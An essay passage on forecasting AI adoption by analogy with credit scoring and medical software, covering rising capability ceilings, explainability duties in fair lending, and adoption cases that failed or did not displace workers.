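The FICO score used by the mortgage agencies hardly changed in two decades, while AI developers release new models every few months, so the main danger for a forecaster is setting the ceiling too low. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single S-curve misleads because each wave of technology raises the ceiling before firms have finished adopting the last. It instead uses three overlapping curves on a ten-point scale: older machine learning contributes 4 points, generative AI and agents 3.5, and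 autonomous systems 2.5.

A rising ceiling affects the later dates much more than the earlier ones. If better AI raised the ceiling for claims from 60% to 80% in 2035, the share on the slow curve would reach 30% in 2042 instead of 2043, but 54% in 2049 instead of 2054.

Lenders also adopted credit scoring in waves. Weinberg describes the scorecards of the 1970s as short-lived because by the early 1990s lenders had moved, for economic reasons, to scores based only on credit history and related financial information. The forty-year history of scoring covers several products, and lenders who gave up one kind of score often went straight to the next.

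Changes to a system can also slow its adoption by making it harder to trust. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, worries that calling AI "normal" implies it will behave as understandably as earlier technologies. His example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which malfunctioned on most of the queries it received for about a day in May 2025. A scorecard's behavior changes only when someone changes the points. AI suppliers can address this by selling a frozen version, as FICO in effect did, and regulated firms will probably demand one. Those firms would give up some of the benefit of rapid improvement for a system they can test once.

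### Explainable points and opaque reasoning

American Banker's *Fair lending laws haven't caught up to AI* argues that the duty to give reasons for refusing a loan might delay AI adoption, because some models do not show how they reached a decision. It adds that, because divorce is a major cause of default, an AI with access to an applicant's bank records and web searches might refuse a loan because it inferred that the applicant was having an affair.

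The Federalist Society's *Opening the Black Box of Lending Compliance* argues that nearly every model is a black box to nearly every customer. It says over 99% of borrowers will never study the statistics behind an ordinary score, yet lenders have complied with the law for decades. It also quotes a 2019 CFPB report as saying that the existing rules have "built-in flexibility" that can suit AI.

The reply is right about customers, but the lender itself has to know the reasons for its decisions. S&P Global (2023) reported that regulated lenders kept to supervised models, which learn from labeled past cases, and that the vendor Zest AI gave lenders documentation of the variables its models used. A large language model has no such list of variables, so its opacity may tightly limit how far lenders can let it decide by itself.

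Lenders could get around the problem by dividing the work. A language model could read the bank statements and fill in the characteristics, and a small statistical model could turn them into a score with clear reasons. A survey would count such a lender as an AI user, but a descendant of the scorecard would still make its decisions. If many firms choose this arrangement, AI could do nearly all the paperwork with almost no change in who or what makes the decisions.

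### The choice of a technology that succeeded

The time credit scoring took to spread can be measured because lenders did adopt it. Medicine offers two cases that ended differently. One is the diagnostic programs that researchers built from experts' rules starting in the 1970s, much as Countrywide later did for loans. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment*, several of them could not handle the full range of cases, and updating their knowledge often meant entering it by hand. Doctors had to retype a long list of facts already recorded elsewhere and had little incentive to do it. Few doctors accepted the programs, which faded from use. An S-curve fitted to their first years would have forecast growth in use that did not happen.

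Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms won payment from insurers and widespread clinical use. Judged by adoption alone, it looks like a success. Yet AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* reports that two physicians, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, called its history unfortunate and warned against repeating it with AI. Approval and payment can spread a method through a profession before anyone has established that it helps, so a standard-setter's quick decision is valuable only to the extent that evidence supports it.

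Mayo Clinic is a more recent example of adoption that did not displace workers. Prospect reports that it uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would no longer be needed.

A forecaster can account for possible failure by giving it a probability. In the insurance example with a standard-setter, AI settles 54% of claims in 2032. If there is a one-in-four chance that insurers try the method and drop it, the expected share falls to about 40%, although the actual share would probably be close to either 54% or zero.
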